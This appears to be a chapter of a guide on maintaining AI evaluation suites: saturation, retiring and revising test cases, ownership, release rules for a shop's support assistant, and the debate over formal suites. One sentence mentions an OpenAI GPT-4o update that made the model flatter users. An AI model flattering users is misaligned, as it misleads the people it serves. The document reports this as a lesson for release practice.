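Even a suite that predicts real use well gets worse at it over time. The online shop changes its refund policy, customers ask about things nobody tested, and new versions of the assistant start to pass cases that used to separate good versions from bad ones. The team has to keep revising the suite while relying on it to decide what to release.

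### When scores stop separating versions

A suite is saturated when systems pass nearly every solvable case and their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose 90 of the shop's 100 cases are easy ones that the assistant always passes, and the other 10 are disputed charges that it handles correctly 20% of the time. If a new model raises that rate to 50%, the overall score rises only from 92% to 95%, even though the assistant now handles more than twice as many disputes correctly.

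According to Anthropic, the code-review start-up Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests were one-shot, so the model had to answer in a single step, but it had improved mainly on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built tests in which the model works as an agent, and these showed the progress much more clearly. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it sells the model, but the lesson is sound. Harder one-shot questions might not have helped, because they would still have left out the long tasks. Willison ran short of tasks hard enough to judge new models, and advises people to keep a note of every task a model fails.

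Low scores can cluster too. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum possible score. If the scores are clustered well below the maximum, they call it stagnation. If five versions of the shop's assistant all score about 60%, they may share a weakness, or the suite may be too noisy or contain broken cases. The team should read the failures before deciding which explanation is right.

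Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated, but that count depends on how they measured uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on that benchmark and the fifth-best 75%, their formula rates it as highly saturated, but the rating would be low if all 500 questions counted. Their finding that private test sets don't prevent saturation is also weak, because only four of the benchmarks were private.

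Another sign of saturation is that small choices in the analysis start to matter. METR (2026) estimates how long a task each model can complete. As its test tasks became too easy, correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but changed those for older models less.

Saturation can also be good news. If the shop's assistant finds every parcel in a varied and well-checked set of cases, the team can work on something else.

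### Adding, moving and retiring cases

The shop moves a capability case to the regression set once the assistant has passed it in every trial for three releases. It doesn't have to run every regression case equally often. *AI Evals* recommends weighing the cost of a check against how often it fails and how much harm a missed failure would do. A code check that costs almost nothing can run on every change even if it always passes. An expensive model judge that always passes should run rarely or be removed, but it should still run before every release if it guards against something serious, such as leaking confidential information. The guide also suggests trying to make a saturated test harder before retiring it.

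Teams keep a suite current by adding cases from new failures. The Claude Code team uses an automatic reviewer to check code changes. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the reviewer's test cases, as Cat Wu of the team told Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). But a team that waits for incidents will miss less visible problems. *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 conversations a week and at least 100 new ones in each longer review, typically every two to four weeks.

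Some cases become wrong. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, an assistant that follows the new policy will fail the case that forbids a refund on day 32. The team should correct the case, record the date and reason, and give the revised suite a new version number.

Changing the suite changes the score, so the team should run the old and new assistants on both versions of the suite:

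| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| **Old assistant** | 90% | 78% |
| **New assistant** | 92% | 83% |

The assistant improved on both suites, but the new cases are harder, so a chart that showed only 90% last month and 83% this month would wrongly suggest that it had got worse. The team should compare the old and new versions on both suites before it switches the old one off. If a supplier later withdraws the old model, the team can regrade the model's stored replies but can't get its answers to new cases.

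METR (2026) made a similar comparison when it revised its tasks. It estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 165 days since 2023 on the old suite, but every 131 days on the new one. The change came from lower estimates for older models. Without results from both suites, a reader might have thought progress had suddenly sped up.

### Who looks after the suite

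*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies in which 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that a dedicated team should own the infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases and run the tests.

Experts can also make tests cheaper. In *Eval Theatre*, the blogger Steve (2026) describes an AI coach that Teresa Torres built to help people interview customers. The coach kept suggesting questions that were too general, such as one about a "typical morning routine". An engineer might have built a model judge to detect them, but Torres knew that words like "usually" and "typically" nearly always mark such questions, so a short code check caught almost everything a human reviewer did.

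At the shop, a support manager should own the criteria because they know the policy and hear the complaints. Support staff and engineers can propose cases, and one engineer keeps the software running. When a prompt fails a case, the case may be wrong, but the prompt's author shouldn't be able to change it alone. Someone with no stake in the prompt should agree first.

### A release rule for the shop's assistant

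The shop writes its rule before it sees the results:

1. **Required checks.** The new version never sends a refund without checking identity, never reveals another customer's details, and makes no more false statements about refunds than the current version.
2. **Overall change.** On 400 held-out cases, a change that costs nothing extra must be unlikely to lower the pass rate by more than one point. A change that raises costs must show a gain that is clearly above zero.
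3. **Groups.** The team reports order status, refunds and disputed charges separately, and investigates any group that gets worse.
4. **Reading.** A support manager who didn't write the prompt reads every conversation that went from pass to fail, and a random sample of the rest.
5. **Staged launch.** The new version goes to 5% of customers for a week, then to half of them, then to everyone.

An assistant that passes every required check may still fail sometimes. If it passes *n* independent trials in a row, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, that is 1%, or 200 conversations a month if the shop handles 20,000. Code can do some of these checks with little effort, so the shop should run thousands of varied trials.

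The second condition is stricter for expensive changes than for cheap ones. Suppose the new version gains three points and the result changes on a tenth of the cases. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the true change probably lies between a loss of 0.1 points and a gain of 6.1. A free prompt edit would pass with this result, but a more expensive model would not. Hu and Tang found that strict significance tests could reject too many good edits during development, so the shop applies this condition only to the version it proposes to release.

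The third condition leads to an investigation rather than automatic rejection because group results are noisy. Even if nothing has really changed, at least one of three groups will fall by more than its standard error about 40% of the time.

A staged launch limits the damage from faults the suite missed, but it can't find them all. A week at 5% gives the shop about 230 conversations. These will almost certainly include a fault that affects one conversation in 50, but have only about a 21% chance of including one that affects one in 1,000. Some faults also take time to appear. In March 2026, a bug made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The company now adds waiting periods and gradual rollouts for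 changes that might make the product less capable.

The evidence will sometimes conflict, and people who want to release will be tempted to trust whichever result favours them. The shop therefore decides in advance what to do:

| Conflict | Decision |
|---|---|
| The score rises, but a required check fails | Block the release |
| The score rises, but the manager finds a serious new fault | Hold the release until the team has written cases for the fault and measured how common it is |
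| The score rises, but fewer live customers get their problems solved | Restore the old version and look for what the suite missed |
| The score doesn't rise, but the manager prefers the new replies | Try the version on a few customers if it passes the required checks |

The second row matters because a reader can notice a problem before anyone has a test for it. OpenAI adopted a similar principle after its GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. One named person at the shop makes any decision the table doesn't cover and writes down the reason.

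### One score or separate thresholds

A single score makes it easy to rank versions, and an automatic optimiser needs one. It also lets an improvement in one quality pay for a loss in another:

| | Weight | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about refunds are true | 40% | 98% | 94% |
| The problem is resolved | 30% | 80% | 82% |
| The reply is clear and polite | 30% | 70% | 85% |
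| **Weighted score** | | **84.2** | **87.7** |

The score rises by 3.5 points while the share of false statements triples, from 2% to 6%. A separate threshold for the share of true statements would block this version.

The more thresholds there are, the more likely a good version is to miss one by chance, and thresholds don't help a team choose between two versions that both pass. The shop should keep a few for serious harms and use a score to rank the versions that pass. *AI Evals* suggests reporting the share of cases that pass every release-blocking check and a separate share for problems the team can tolerate.

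When a suite reports separate numbers, somebody still has to judge how much each one matters. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision about a month later. By Anthropic's account, the tests detected the loss but the company misjudged how much users would mind, although InfoQ (2026) lists this among three problems that the tests failed to catch.

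### Whether product teams need a formal suite

Supporters of formal suites say the suites make changing models faster and safer. Anthropic says that teams without one face weeks of testing when a new model arrives, while teams with one can upgrade in days. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a suite at Descript that is built from real users' video projects and measures quality, cost and speed in under six hours for each model change. The Claude Code team also runs its full set of tests on every new model. Suites sometimes stop bad releases, as when the team behind the support agent Fin blocked a version that made more false statements.

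The sceptics object to different things. The founder of AgentOps, a start-up that raised money to sell evaluation tools, argues in *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't* that most teams need logging, quality assurance and taste instead. But the founder mainly objects to bought-in software with generic scores, and recommends that teams build their own tests. Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, writing for O'Reilly, accept testing before release but think teams expect too much of it. A support bot that succeeds in 95% of 5,000 daily conversations still fails 250 times a day, often in ways nobody anticipated. Steve complains that many suites produce numbers that never change a decision.

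Supporters of evaluation suites admit that keeping one current takes substantial work. *AI Evals* says a model judge needs labelled examples and weekly maintenance. It also says that its creators have spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. Much of that time goes into reading conversations, which most sceptics would want a team to do anyway.

Claude Code's history offers evidence for both sides. Its developers began by making quick changes in response to feedback from Anthropic's staff and outside users, which shows that a successful product can start without a formal suite. They added tests later, first for narrow qualities such as concision and file edits, and then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Wu told Willison that a new feature must still reach a set number of active users inside the company, and keep enough of them, before it goes to the public.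 But neither staff use nor tests initially reproduced the problems of spring 2026, partly because many employees weren't using the same build as customers. Wu also said the team works hard to prevent regressions but doesn't have "complete confidence" that changes to the product's prompt improve the output.

Claude Code is also unusual because the programmers who build it use it all day. The shop's engineers rarely dispute a card payment, so they would learn much less from using their own assistant.

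There is little evidence beyond such experiences. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial with real users. Fifteen had no set of test cases with expected outputs and relied on methods such as A/B tests and user feedback. In a separate survey, 74% of those who answered the question about evaluation used people to check outputs. So a team can get an agent into use without a formal suite. But the study didn't compare the quality of products with and without suites, and it left out products that never reached users. Many of the agents also had a person checking their work, unlike the shop's assistant.

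In *AlphaEval*'s survey, 63% of companies had low confidence that model updates improved their products. This suggests a need for better measurement, but not for any particular kind. Neither study shows that a suite causes fewer regressions or faster upgrades. A company with many similar products could test this by giving suites to a random half and counting the faults that reach users in each half.

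Until somebody does, the shop has good reason to keep a small suite, because its assistant handles money without supervision and customers can't tell when a statement about a refund is false. Steve proposes two ways to check whether the suite is worth its upkeep. The shop can reintroduce a fault the team has already fixed and see whether the score falls, or it can name the last decision that a result changed. The second test doesn't suit checks for rare disasters, which may go years without a failure, so the shop should judge those by whether they catch a fault it has planted. If a time-consuming check of ordinary quality has changed no decisions in six months, the team should drop it and spend the time reading conversations.
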